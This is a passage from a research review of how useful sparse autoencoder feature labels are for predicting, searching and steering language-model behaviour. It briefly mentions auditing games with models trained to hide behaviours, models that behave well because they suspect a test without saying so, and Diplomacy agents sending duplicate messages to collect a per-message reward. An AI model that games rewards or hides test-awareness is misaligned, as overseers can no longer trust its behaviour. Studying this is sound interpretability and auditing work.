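The text describes ten games per condition, which gives a t of about 2.06 and a p between 0.05 and 0.07, depending on the version of the test. The reported t of 2.91 requires 20 games per condition. If the figures after ± are standard errors rather than standard deviations, t is only about 0.65. The evidence for any gain is therefore weaker than reported, unless the study ran twice as many games as the text describes.

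Even a solid gain wouldn't show that the labels were responsible, because the added instructions included 30 sample messages and no control condition offered other advice of similar length. Yan and colleagues attribute all ten behaviours to groups of SAE features, but two of the behaviours, attacking Germany and taking risks, match hypotheses from the summaries. Some examples also don't fit their headings. One of the three examples of bold openings gives its priority as "secure safe moves, avoid early conflict".

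The features may have been more useful for suggesting where to look. One feature fired when agents sent duplicate messages, a behavior that makes sense because training gave a small reward for each message. While investigating this, Yan and colleagues unexpectedly found that agents had also started writing duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. A keyword search confirmed both patterns. Nobody measured how long it would have taken to find the duplicate diary entries by reading the games.

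### What people do with features that have no labels

A label has to be better than the evidence it summarises, so it helps to know how well people do with unlabelled features. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, gave five PhD students 30 minutes to explore a model that sorts news articles into four topics. The students used a tool called SAEfarer, which shows features without written labels. They could see text snippets that activated each feature, along with the model's right and wrong predictions on the articles those snippets came from. They could also type in their own text to see whether it activated the feature.

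The students gave it an average usability score of 79 out of 100, which counts as "good" on a standard scale. Kerrigan and colleagues had no comparison group and did not measure whether the students could predict the classifier's answers, so the study can't show whether features, labeled or not, helped them do so.

The snippets were often too short for the students to tell what a feature represented or whether the classifier had really made a mistake. If a student copied a snippet into the test box, the feature might fire differently, because its activation could depend on text outside the snippet. An explainer that works from snippets has the same problem. Kerrigan and colleagues conclude that users need better ways to check their own understanding of a feature.

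SAEfarer links features to the model's output, which an ordinary label does not do. A user can, for example, rank features by how often the classifier mistakes science articles for business ones when each feature fires. But the link is a correlation, so a feature that often fires on misclassified articles may play no part in causing the mistakes.

The 2021 crowd study by Wong and colleagues measured how well people could predict what an image classifier would do. Participants saw pictures of features and the weight the classifier gave to each, instead of text labels. They could predict a classifier that used few features per class much better than an ordinary one.

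Both classifiers had the same set of features available, and participants saw them in the same format. The classifiers differed in the last step, which combined 2,048 features for each class in one and only 20 or 30 in the other. People predicted the second classifier better because a few features accounted for most of its decision. When limited to its ten most heavily weighted features per class, the standard version of the ordinary image classifier identified 58% of images correctly, compared with 74% when it used all of them. The version with few features identified 70% with its top ten and 72% with all of them.

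Even perfect labels for the most important features won't be enough to predict a model's answer if that answer also depends on hundreds of others. The choice of features shown to the reader matters too, since seeing five of an ordinary classifier's most important features gave people almost no help.

Wong and colleagues also give an example of a successful prediction about text. They made word clouds for the features of a model that detects toxic comments. Other researchers had trained the model not to treat mentions of religion or nationality as toxic, but the word clouds suggested that it now treated them as evidence that a comment was harmless. Wong and colleagues therefore predicted that adding such a word to a toxic comment would lower its score, and it did. In three examples, adding "christianity" lowered the score slightly (by 0.03 to 0.06), from just above the threshold of 0.5 to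 just below it.

Explanations aren't always useful, however, even when the model is simple. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants could edit texts and watch how a model's predictions and explanations changed. When they later had to predict its output on new texts, they did only slightly better than guessing, and explanations gave no measurable improvement. This was true even for a linear model, which adds up a weight for each word. Seeing accurate weights evidently didn't enable participants to apply them to new texts.

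### Would an edit change the model's behaviour?

Language models can take the reader's place in such experiments and answer thousands of questions. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used them in *Would This Change Your Answer?* to test whether labels and two other interpretability tools help a reader predict the effect of editing a prompt. They adapted the counterfactual test that Chen and colleagues used for models' explanations of their own answers, replacing the explanation with the tool's output.

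The questions come from a pipeline called CHIVE, which looks for odd behaviour in models' responses to real users. In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a script containing this function:

randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min

Gemma usually gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when it is actually 2 to 11. To find out why, an investigating agent, Claude Opus 4.6, changed the prompt in several ways and collected 30 new responses for each change. Gemma made the mistake in 26 of the 30 original responses but in only one of 30 after the agent renamed the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", so the original names apparently caused the mistake. Removing the rest of the script made little difference.

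CHIVE turns such experiments into claims that a certain edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the edit changed the frequency by at least 50 points, and false if the change was no more than 15. Karvonen and colleagues leave out edits with effects in between, so that random variation between responses is unlikely to affect whether a claim counts as true. The false claims are plausible because they describe edits the investigating agent chose to try. A separate language model describes each edit without being shown its result, to avoid giving away the answer.

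For Gemma, the pipeline produced 4,433 claims from 1,408 investigations. Karvonen and colleagues kept those with a concrete cause, balanced true and false claims, and removed edits that changed several things at once or whose effects they couldn't reproduce. This left 1,294 claims.

The reader is another language model, usually Claude Opus 4.8. In the baseline condition, it sees the original conversation and the claim, and estimates the probability that the claim is true. In the SAE condition, it can also make up to five requests, each for the features active at up to 32 tokens. For each token, it receives the 15 most active features with their Neuronpedia labels. It can therefore see up to 2,400 entries, though many will be repeats.

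The other two tools also read activations. The natural language autoencoder described earlier turns an activation into a passage of text, and an activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. The measure is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the reader gives a true claim a higher probability than a false one.

| Reader | Conversation only | With SAE labels | With natural language autoencoder | With activation oracle |
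|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.812 | 0.808 | 0.810 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.809 | 0.812 | 0.810 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.746 | 0.654 | 0.784 |

None of the tools improved any reader's predictions, and SAE labels made Gemini's clearly worse. The result was the same when Karvonen and colleagues replaced Gemma with Qwen3-8B as the model to predict, and again when they let Qwen3-8B reason before answering. Predictions also didn't improve when they varied the number of requests and tokens, put back the claims they had filtered out, or had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings.

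This is stronger evidence than the Diplomacy study because it has far more items, its answers come from experiments on the model itself, and the features belong to the model whose behaviour the reader must predict. Some of the researchers also helped to develop the natural language autoencoder or the activation oracle, so they had no obvious motive to show that such tools fail.

The labels changed the answers of the reader, Opus 4.8, on 13% of the true claims and 8% of the false ones, usually towards "this edit won't matter". These rounded figures imply that about 56 answers changed from wrong to right and 82 from right to wrong, which lowered accuracy by roughly two points. The area under the ROC curve hardly changed because it depends on how the reader ranks the claims, which a general shift towards lower probabilities barely affects.

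### Why the labels didn't help

Karvonen and colleagues think that the tools describe the parts of an explanation without connecting them. In the randomNum case, the reader needs to know whether the parameter names cause the mistake. The tools' outputs usually mention both what the edit changes and the behaviour, but almost never a causal link between them.

Karvonen and colleagues checked this for the natural language autoencoder, using 479 claims where the edit changed the behaviour. A language-model judge found an explicit statement of the cause for only three of them, or 0.6%. They left SAE labels out of this analysis because those labels are harder to interpret, but the link seems even more likely to be missing there. Each SAE label describes a single feature, usually by what makes it fire, so a list of labels can include "parameter names" and "ranges of numbers" without indicating that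 one leads to the other.

The reader can also see the conversation, and most labels describe something visible there. Vaguer clues in the autoencoder's output also overlapped with what the reader could already see. They appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, so they carried some information, but adding them to the reader's own predictions raised the score by only 0.001.

Clues can also mislead. In one case, Gemma had to look up the goals of streamers on Twitch, a video site, and chose a channel the user hadn't mentioned, "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The natural language autoencoder described famous streamers at that point, and xqc is one, so the reader concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity and that changing the default would have no effect. Without the autoencoder, the reader had leaned slightly towards the right answer.

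A label would help a reader most when something important in the model isn't visible in the text. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this is why similar tools have done better in auditing games, where researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour. The training can activate concepts that appear nowhere in the prompt, and a reader can notice that they are out of place. In ordinary conversations, the cause of the model's behaviour is usually something in the prompt.

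### Is this a fair test of labels?

In this test, the reader can look at Gemma's activations but can't edit the prompt or change a feature to see what happens, because either would mean running the experiment the reader is supposed to predict, or something close to it. This restriction makes sense for measuring prediction, but it excludes one of the main uses of labels, which is choosing a feature to change. A label might help with that choice even if it doesn't reveal a cause.

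Anyone who can run the model can answer these questions without a tool by making the edit. Karvonen and colleagues present the test as a stand-in for questions that are harder to check, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested but didn't mention it. They consider failure on the easier questions a bad sign for the harder ones. That is reasonable when the harder question is about causes. But an investigator may only want to know whether the model represents the conversation as a test, and a label could show this even if the representation doesn't affect the model's behavior.

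Some researchers argue that interpretability tools are better at suggesting explanations than at choosing between them. Karvonen and colleagues examined four cases of strange behaviour that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had explained using natural language autoencoders. Karvonen's group described each behaviour, but not its explanation, to two older Claude models and asked for five guesses at the cause. In every case, both models included the published explanation in their first three guesses at least 60% of the time. If a capable model can guess the cause from the behaviour alone, the tool's suggestion adds little. Four cases aren't many, and Karvonen and colleagues accept that tools may still be valuable for scanning large numbers of conversations for anything unusual.

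The reader may also have had no room to improve, because some effects may be unpredictable until someone runs the edit. The upper limit on prediction is unknown, but it seems to be above the baseline in at least one setting. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims about its own behaviour. On the unfiltered claims, it scored 0.015 higher than Opus 4.8 working from the conversation alone (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.027).

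A weaker reader might have gained more from the labels. In a related experiment, Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour and gave the explanations to five other models. The explanations helped the weakest models but misled the strongest, which could already predict well from the conversation. No people took part in either experiment. A person searching a long conversation for the cause of a mistake could benefit from a list of labels, even if the labels are redundant for Opus 4.8. But the person could also be misled by the list, as some of Yan and colleagues' volunteers may have been.

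Neither study varied the quality of the labels, so neither can show whether a higher automated score makes a label more useful for prediction. Karvonen and colleagues used whatever labels Neuronpedia had. To test whether the scores matter, they could give the reader the same claims and features with high-scoring labels, low-scoring labels, or labels shuffled between features. If the reader predicted equally well in all three conditions, better labels would be unlikely to help with this task.

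## Can the right feature be found by searching its label?

Readers in the previous experiments received preselected features, but people often start with a concept and have to find the feature for it. Someone who wants to watch, steer or audit how a model handles deadlines can't read 16,384 labels, so they search the labels for "deadlines".

### Searching by label and searching by activation

Most label searches use an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The model converts every label once, then converts the query, and the software returns the labels whose lists are closest to the query's. A search for "due dates" can therefore find the label "months in deadlines", although the two share no words. The user then opens the results to check what activates each feature.

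An activation search uses features' responses to text instead of their labels. The user collects texts that contain the concept and similar texts that don't, runs them all through the model and its SAE, and ranks the features by how much more strongly they activate on the first group. This takes more work than searching labels, and the result depends on the texts. If every example of a deadline is an email, the top feature may be one for emails.

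Searching labels and comparing activations can find different features. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) had a language model answer the same questions in several tones, then looked for features that fired on more of the answers in one tone than of the ordinary answers. For the "organized" tone, the top feature's label was "Q/A transition points in educational content". A language-model judge gave this label half marks for resembling "organized". But for that tone, the researchers had told the model to write its answers as a list of frequently asked questions, so the label described the change quite well. A search of the labels for "organized" would probably have missed this feature.

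### Hits and misses

Suppose that 8 of an SAE's 16,384 features concern deadlines. A label search returns 20 features, and 5 of them are among the 8:

precision = 5 / 20 = 25%

recall = 5 / 8 = 62.5%

Twenty features picked at random would include an average of 0.01 relevant ones, so the search is about 500 times better than chance even though three-quarters of its results are irrelevant. Low precision wastes some of the user's time, since they have to open 20 pages to find five useful features. Low recall is harder to deal with because the user doesn't know that three features are missing.

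Returning a longer list usually raises recall but lowers precision. If the search returned 100 features, including 7 of the 8 relevant features, recall would be 87.5% and precision 7%. Jiang and colleagues have a language model read the list of labels and keep only the relevant ones. This can improve precision, but it can't recover a feature that the first search missed.

Measuring recall requires a way to find the relevant features without relying on their labels. Checking a random sample isn't practical, because a sample of 1,000 features would contain about 0.5 relevant features on average. An activation search is more promising, although it can miss features too.

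### What an empty result means

A search for "deadlines" may find nothing suitable because the SAE has no such feature, or because the feature has a wrong label, a vague one such as "dates and times", or no label at all. The search results look the same in every case.

Jiang and colleagues planted a few texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian with lots of emojis, in a collection of about 1,000, then looked for pairs of features that fired on the same texts. Using an SAE with 16,000 features for Gemma 2 2B, they found none of the planted combinations. None of the SAE's labels contained "Croatian" or "Slavic", so they concluded that it probably lacked the relevant features.

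It is plausible that a small SAE has no feature for Croatian, but searching the labels can't establish this, because such a feature might be labeled "text in foreign languages". To check, someone could run Croatian and Polish texts through the SAE and see whether any feature responds only to the Croatian ones.

Some features have no label to search. For their main experiments, Jiang and colleagues used an SAE with 65,536 features that the company Goodfire trained on Llama 3.3 70B. They found existing labels for 61,521, which leaves 4,015 (6%) without one. They suggest these labels may be missing because Goodfire removed many harmful features. If so, the missing labels are concentrated among the features a safety auditor is most likely to search for. A search also misses features that fire too rarely to get a label.

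Missing labels matter less when a method selects features by their activations. In *Follow the Features*, Swift and Psounis (2026) use SAE features to choose small sets of training examples. They rank features by how strongly and consistently they activate across a dataset, then look up the top ones on Neuronpedia, which hosts labels for Gemma Scope 2, a collection of SAEs for Gemma 3. A missing label would make the choice harder to understand, but it wouldn't change which examples the method selects.

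Their ranking put the same four features at the top for two different collections of instructions. An activation search therefore needs contrasting texts, because ranking by strength alone probably picks out features that are active on almost any text of the kind being searched.

### Split and absorbed features

A concept can also be spread across several features. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs of several sizes on more than 420,000 astronomy and computer science abstracts. They examined how a feature in a small SAE can split into several narrower ones in a larger SAE. They also found families of features within a single SAE, each with a broad "parent" and several narrower "children".

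Suppose the 8 deadline features split into 24, including ones for tax returns, library books and grant applications. A search that returns 20 features can then find at most 20 of the 24, a recall of 83%. Recall would probably be lower, because the label "library loan periods" may match a query about libraries better than one about deadlines.

Absorption causes a different kind of miss. If a general maths feature no longer fires on algebra, a search for "maths" will still find the feature, but a user who relies on it to find mathematical texts will miss the ones about algebra. Even a search with perfect recall of features can therefore have poor recall of the texts the user wants.

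### Using labelled features to find text

O'Neill and colleagues' study was one of the first to apply SAEs to text embeddings, the lists of numbers that label search also uses. GPT-4o wrote the feature labels, and GPT-4o mini used them to predict whether each feature would fire. The median correlation between GPT-4o mini's confidence that a feature would fire and whether it did was between 0.85 and 0.98 for the astronomy SAEs, but only 0.65 to 0.71 for the computer science ones. Labels scored lower for larger SAEs, which tend to have more specific features.

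They used these features to adjust searches. Their SAE breaks a query's embedding into features, the user turns one up or down, and the decoder builds a new embedding to search with. The labels describe what adjusting each feature is supposed to do. The correlations above measure how well the labels predict activation, not whether the adjusted search finds better papers.

Jiang and colleagues tested retrieval directly, using queries that described properties of a text rather than its subject, such as "the model admits it lacks information". For each query, they searched the feature labels, had a language model discard some of the hits and rank the rest, and scored every text by a weighted sum of the remaining features' activations. They ran 30 to 50 queries on each of six collections of 10,000 texts.

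The strongest competing method, which used no features, had a language model write example phrases that might appear in a matching text and an OpenAI embedding model find documents similar to those phrases. The table gives mean average precision, which applies the calculation behind the purity score described earlier to each query and averages the results. A score of 1 means every relevant text ranks above every irrelevant one.

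| Collection | Example phrases | SAE features | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts to chatbots | 0.412 | 0.361 | 0.470 |
| Chatbot responses | 0.373 | 0.418 | 0.476 |
| Reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 | 0.333 | 0.409 | 0.396 |
| The Pile (mostly web text) | 0.446 | 0.443 | 0.530 |
| Biology abstracts | 0.524 | 0.529 | 0.585 |
| Short stories | 0.406 | 0.468 | 0.496 |

SAE features scored higher than example phrases on four of the six collections, though one of those leads was only 0.005. They averaged 0.438, against 0.416 for example phrases, which is a small advantage when the two methods' scores can differ by 0.6 on a single query. Combining the two methods raised the average to 0.492 and gave the best score on every collection except the DeepSeek-R1 reasoning. So the features seem to be most useful as an addition to ordinary search.

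A language model also judged which texts were relevant. Jiang and colleagues chose each method's settings by average performance on these same collections, so both methods might score somewhat lower on new queries.

The results for individual queries show how much a good label can promise without delivering:

| What the query describes | Label of the top feature | Example phrases | SAE features |
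|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts that mix languages | "User's turn to speak in multi-language conversations" | 0.235 | 0.810 |
| Responses stuck in a loop | "Model is stuck in a repetitive output loop" | 0.129 | 0.532 |
| Requests for humour | "Discussion or requests for humorous content" | 0.860 | 0.443 |
| Philosophical questions | "Fundamental philosophical or existential questions being posed" | 0.577 | 0.114 |
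| Brief responses | "Instructions requesting brief or concise responses" | 0.657 | 0.434 |

*These are the queries with some of the largest gains and losses, so they aren't typical.*

The loop query shows an advantage of SAE features, which could detect repetition itself and not just discussion of it. The features found a French text that kept repeating "de la peur", while an ordinary embedding search returned text about a model's memory becoming corrupted.

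The label for philosophical questions fits its query about as well as a label can, yet retrieval was poor. The feature may not activate on many philosophical questions, or other features on the list may have brought in irrelevant texts. A user couldn't have predicted either problem from the label. For brief responses, a careful user could have noticed that the label refers to requests for brevity, not to brief answers. The embedding search matched the label to the query by subject and didn't distinguish between the two.

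### Would better labels improve the search?

Jiang and colleagues found that retrieval was poor on every collection when they gave almost all the weight to the single top-ranked feature, which they attribute to labels being too fine-grained and imprecise. Skipping the language model's check of the hits made results slightly worse. Writing new labels for all the features, using examples from the Pile and from chats with language models, improved retrieval on similar kinds of text.

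The last result is the most informative because it comes from changing the labels while keeping the features and queries the same. It suggests that labels affect whether a search succeeds, and that they work best on text like the examples used to write them. It doesn't show that a higher automated score leads to better retrieval, since the comparison was between two sets of labels, not between high-scoring and low-scoring ones.

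Retrieval also depends on the SAE. On smaller Gemma models, it improved when the SAE had more features, and the number of features made more difference than the size of the model. Wider SAEs have more split features and lower sensitivity, but in these tests the benefit of having a feature for the right concept evidently outweighed those drawbacks.

Labels were less successful for sorting tweets by sentiment or emotion. Jiang and colleagues selected features whose labels resembled their queries and grouped the tweets by those features alone. They found no combination of queries and number of features that reproduced the human categories, but general-purpose embeddings also failed.

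### Finding the feature first and reading its label afterwards

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues) argues that SAEs may be less effective for acting on known concepts but are especially good for discovering unknown ones. Searching labels requires knowing the concept in advance, so on this view it doesn't use SAEs for what they do best. The alternative is to use the data to select features, and use labels only to interpret the ones selected.

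Jiang and colleagues found that, in the data used to train the open model Tulu 3, features for maths and lists in the prompts tended to occur with a feature for hope in the responses. This was because many answers to maths problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct", and tests confirmed that Tulu 3 had learned to write it. Someone would be unlikely to search for "hope" in a collection of maths problems. A language model asked to find correlations in the same data did not find this one.

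Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, turned this approach into a general method called HypotheSAEs. They train a small SAE on embeddings of texts, such as news headlines, and use regression to select the features that best predict an outcome, such as clicks. GPT-4o then labels only those features, and each label becomes a hypothesis, for example that headlines get fewer clicks if they ask the reader a question.

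A feature may predict clicks well while its label doesn't, so Movva and colleagues worked out how much a bad label can cost. Let S be the difference in the average outcome between texts with and without something, for an outcome between 0 and 1. Then:

S(label) ≥ S(feature) − δ

δ = (1 − the lower of precision and recall) / (the lower of the shares of texts without the feature and without the labelled concept)

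Suppose a feature fires on 5% of headlines, and those headlines are clicked 30 percentage points more often than the rest. The label has a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 0.8, so δ is about 0.2 / 0.94, or 0.21. The formula then guarantees that click rates differ by at least 9 points between headlines that match the label and those that don't. If precision falls to 0.7, δ rises to 0.32 and the formula guarantees nothing. This is a worst case, so a fairly good label may still predict clicks well, but it isn't guaranteed to.

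Movva and colleagues compared their method with three others that don't use an SAE. BERTopic groups texts into topics. NLParam trains a small neural network to predict the outcome and has a language model label its neurons. HypoGeniC asks a language model for hypotheses directly. Each method produced 20 hypotheses for each of three datasets. The table shows how many had a statistically significant link to the outcome in new texts, after controlling for the method's other hypotheses.

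| Method | Headlines and clicks | Restaurant reviews and ratings | Speeches in Congress and party | Total out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 |

HypoGeniC's hypotheses predicted restaurant ratings slightly better overall, but some were little more than the claim that unhappy customers give low ratings. HypotheSAEs produced more specific labels, such as mentions of food poisoning or dishonest business practices.

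Labels also had an advantage over keywords. An earlier study of Congress found that Democrats used the phrase "oil companies" more often, which doesn't show whether they supported or opposed the companies. The corresponding label was "criticizes oil companies or oil industry practices". In a longer run with 100 hypotheses, 33 were significant, and 28 of those remained significant after Movva and colleagues controlled for the earlier study's key phrases.

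This study also has some evidence that automated scores matter. HypotheSAEs writes three labels per feature and keeps the one that does best on a detection-style test, as measured by F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Movva and colleagues found that labels with higher scores predicted the outcome better. But GPT-4o mini applied the labels in both the scoring and the final test, so a label that suits this model would do well on both. The method still did better than BERTopic without the selection step, and skipping it reduced the cost for the Congress data from $1.29 to $0.15.

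GPT-4o mini also decided which texts fitted each hypothesis in the table above, so the results show that a language model can apply the labels to new texts. People may do worse with a hypothesis that helps language models, as Yan and colleagues' Diplomacy study showed.

*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends the selection step so that researchers can control for other variables. For example, this could prevent a feature from being selected only because it tracks the year a text was written.

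### Can AI agents find a given feature?

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested search by activation alone. It gave AI agents a concept, such as Portuguese text or job postings, and asked them to find which of the 131,072 features in an SAE for Gemma 2 9B best represents it. The agents had no internet access and could not look up labels. They wrote their own test texts, up to 64 at a time, and could either see which features fired most strongly or measure how strongly particular features fired.

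Tan and colleagues ran ten agents on 20 concepts and compared the feature each agent chose with a reference feature from Neuronpedia, using texts the agents hadn't seen. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect), the best agent's features scored 92.9 and the reference features 98.9 for separating texts with the concept from texts without it. The gap was larger for how prominently the features fired, where the best agent scored 75 on a measure that sets the reference at 100. Overall scores, which also count steering, were 65.8 for the best agent and 85.6 for the reference.

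A feature can separate texts perfectly without being prominent. GPT-5.6 Sol found a feature that fired more on every Portuguese text than on any other text in the test. But the feature scored only 4 for prominence, which means that its average position in the list of all features, active and inactive, was about 49 times further down than the reference feature's.

Good contrasting texts clearly helped. While looking for a cat feature, Claude Opus 5 found one that fired on sentences about cats (32.9) but also on "Copycat killer" (44.0) and "Catalytic converter" (24.5). The model rejected this feature because it detected the letters "cat". A search for the label "cat" might have returned either this feature or the right one.

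But agents also misread their own results. In one search for a Portuguese feature, Opus 5 wrote matching sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and English, then chose a feature that fired more strongly on the English sentence (4.5) than on the Portuguese one (3.8). In a search for a feature that detects descriptions of symptoms, GLM-5.2 accepted one that fired strongly on a medical history with no symptoms in it.

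More searching did not reliably help either. Kimi K3 had the highest overall score and wrote an average of 39 texts per concept, while GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 115 and came seventh. Even writing 39 texts is much more work than typing a query, so a label search could still be the better way to start.

None of these studies measured how well people find features by searching labels. Tan and colleagues' agents had no labels, and in Jiang and colleagues' retrieval tests, language models judged the relevance of the results. The 20 concepts in *SAEScientist-Bench* would suit a study with people. One group could search labels, another could search by activation, and a third could do both. Researchers could then test the features each group chose on the same hidden texts. The study should also include a few concepts for which the SAE has no good feature, to see whether participants who find nothing correctly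 conclude that there is none.

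## Does steering a feature do what its label says?

Someone who has found a feature may want to use it to change the model's behavior. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic amplified a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model started talking about the bridge. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) explains that such experiments were meant to verify the researchers' interpretations of features. Later studies have tried to measure how often a label predicts a feature's effect, which a few striking examples don't show.

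### The steering formula

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, write the usual method as:

x′ = x + α m v

Here x is the list of activations at one token, and v is the feature's column of the SAE's decoder, scaled to a length of 1. The number m is a typical size for the feature, such as its highest recorded activation, and α is the steering factor the user chooses. If m is 20, a steering factor of 0.5 adds 10 units of v. A negative factor suppresses the feature.

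Some studies instead clamp the feature, setting its activation to a fixed value a. If the activation was f, this adds (a − f) times the feature's direction, so the size of the change varies from token to token. With either method, researchers usually steer at every token, including many where the feature would not have been active.

The steering formula uses only the decoder, while a label written from activating text describes what the encoder detects, which determines when the feature fires. Training the SAE links the two, because a feature's decoder direction has to help rebuild the activations on which the feature fires. But it doesn't control what the model's later layers do with that direction.

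There is also reason to expect a mismatch because a language model predicts the next token, so a feature that recognises a word may be useful mainly for predicting what comes after it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes a feature in Gemma 2 that fires on "primary". When the researchers steered strongly with it, the model wrote "school school school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A label such as "the word 'primary'" would correctly describe what activates the feature, but not what steering with it produces.

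### Input scores and output scores

Arad and colleagues measured the two roles separately. For each feature, they multiplied its decoder direction by the matrix that converts the model's last-layer activations into token scores, then listed the 20 highest-scoring tokens. The input score is the share of the feature's top-activating tokens that appear on this list. The "primary" feature has an input score of 0.82 because the list consists largely of variants of "primary" and the feature fires on the same words.

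The output score measures whether steering makes the listed tokens more likely. Arad and colleagues gave the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and steered with a factor of 10. They then took the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens and calculated:

P = (1 − r / V) × p

where r is the token's rank among all V tokens in the vocabulary and p is its probability. The output score is P with steering minus P without it. If steering puts "hair" at the top of the ranking with a probability of 0.8, the score is about 0.8. The "primary" feature scores 0.000005.

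Among 100 random features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, few had high scores on both measures. Features in the first half of the model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, and this pattern reversed in the last third. One late feature had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and moderate steering with it produced a sentence about a girl with messy hair. None of the tokens that most activate this feature are among the hair words it promotes, so a label based only on the activating tokens would probably miss what the feature does. Lin's labelling method, described earlier, shows the explainer the tokens a feature promotes, partly to deal with cases like this.

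Even features with high scores on both measures can have unexpected effects. One fires on "contact" and has a fairly high output score (0.22), but steering with it made the model write "lenses" repeatedly. "Lenses" is further down the same list, presumably because it often follows "contact".

The output score depends on a short list of tokens, so it can miss features that steer well. For example, a feature that makes text more formal might get a low score because it doesn't raise the probability of any one word by much.

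### Writing labels from the output side

If a label describes the wrong side of a feature, one remedy is to give the explainer different evidence. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared three sources:

- **Activating inputs.** The explainer sees the text on which the feature fires most strongly, as in most current pipelines.
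- **Vocabulary projection.** The explainer sees the tokens at the top and bottom of the list that Arad and colleagues also used, 50 from each end.
- **Changed tokens.** The researchers run 32 random snippets through the model with and without the feature turned up, and show the explainer the tokens whose scores changed most.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that, for Gemma 2 2B, producing labels from activating inputs takes about 140 times as much computation as using vocabulary projection and 390 times as much as using changed tokens.

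They tested every label on both the input and output sides. In the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro read the label and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The label passed if the first five activated the feature more on average than the other five. This is a lenient standard. For a feature that fires on months in deadlines, the label "month names" would pass if only one of the first five sentences mentioned a deadline.

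In the output test, the model wrote 12 short texts while the researchers steered the labeled feature, and 12 more while they steered each of two random features. GPT-4o mini read the label and had to pick the matching set of texts from the three, so guessing would be right 33% of the time. The table gives the share of correct choices for SAE features from three models. The residual stream is the running total of activations that each layer reads and adds to, and MLP layers are one of the components that add to it.

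| SAE features | Label from activating inputs | From vocabulary projection | From changed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, residual stream | 49.2% | 56.5% | 54.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MLP layers | 49.6% | 48.2% | 53.1% |
| GPT-2 small, residual stream | 44.1% | 42.8% | 43.4% |
| GPT-2 small, MLP layers | 34.0% | 38.3% | 36.5% |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues conclude that labels from activating inputs are generally worse at describing a feature's effect. The difference is clear for Gemma's residual stream, where the gaps are about 6 and 7 points. The evidence in the other rows is weaker, because no gap exceeds 4.3 points and each figure has a margin of error of 2 to 3 points. For GPT-2's residual stream, labels from activating inputs scored slightly higher. They did much better than the other labels on the input test. For Llama's MLP layers, they passed 56% of the time, compared with 20%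 for vocabulary projection and 25% for changed tokens.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues got the best results by combining all three sources, either by giving the explainer all the raw evidence at once or by joining the three finished labels. Joined labels did best on the output test, scoring about 66% for features in the residual stream. If the judge guesses whenever a label doesn't help, about half of these labels were informative about the output, compared with about a quarter of Gemma's labels from activating inputs.

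But joining labels can lower their score on the input test. For Llama's MLP layers, joined labels passed only 39% of the time, compared with 56% for labels based on activating inputs alone and 63% when the explainer was given the raw evidence. No single method was best at describing both what activates a feature and what it promotes, so a labelling tool could show a separate label for each.

A feature's input label often differs from its output label. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared input labels, based on activating inputs, with output labels, based on vocabulary projection, for 100 Gemma features, choosing only features whose labels had passed both tests. The two labels were similar for 41 features. For 23, the output label was a broader version of the input label, and for another 23, the two labels made sense only together. For example, one feature fires on sentences about business competition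 and promotes words about war, which makes sense for phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". The labels for the remaining 13 had no clear connection.

Researchers can also use output-side evidence to label features that never fired on the stored text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used it to write inputs for such "dead" features in Gemma 2 2B, and activated 62% of those in the residual stream and 9% of those in MLP layers.

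### How well do labelled features steer?

The output test measures only whether a judge can tell one feature's effect from another's. A user who steers towards a concept also wants the model to keep writing sensible answers. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering methods, tests this by giving the model ordinary instructions while steering it towards a concept. A language model then rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria: whether it includes the concept, relates to the instruction, and is fluent.

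The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

If any rating is zero, the score is zero. An answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 gets 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. An answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 0 gets 0, although its ordinary average would be 1.33. This rule stops a method from scoring well by filling every answer with the concept and ignoring the instruction. Weak steering tends to give a zero for the concept, and strong steering a zero for fluency, so the score depends heavily on the steering factor. Researchers choose the factor using some of the instructions and report the score on the others.

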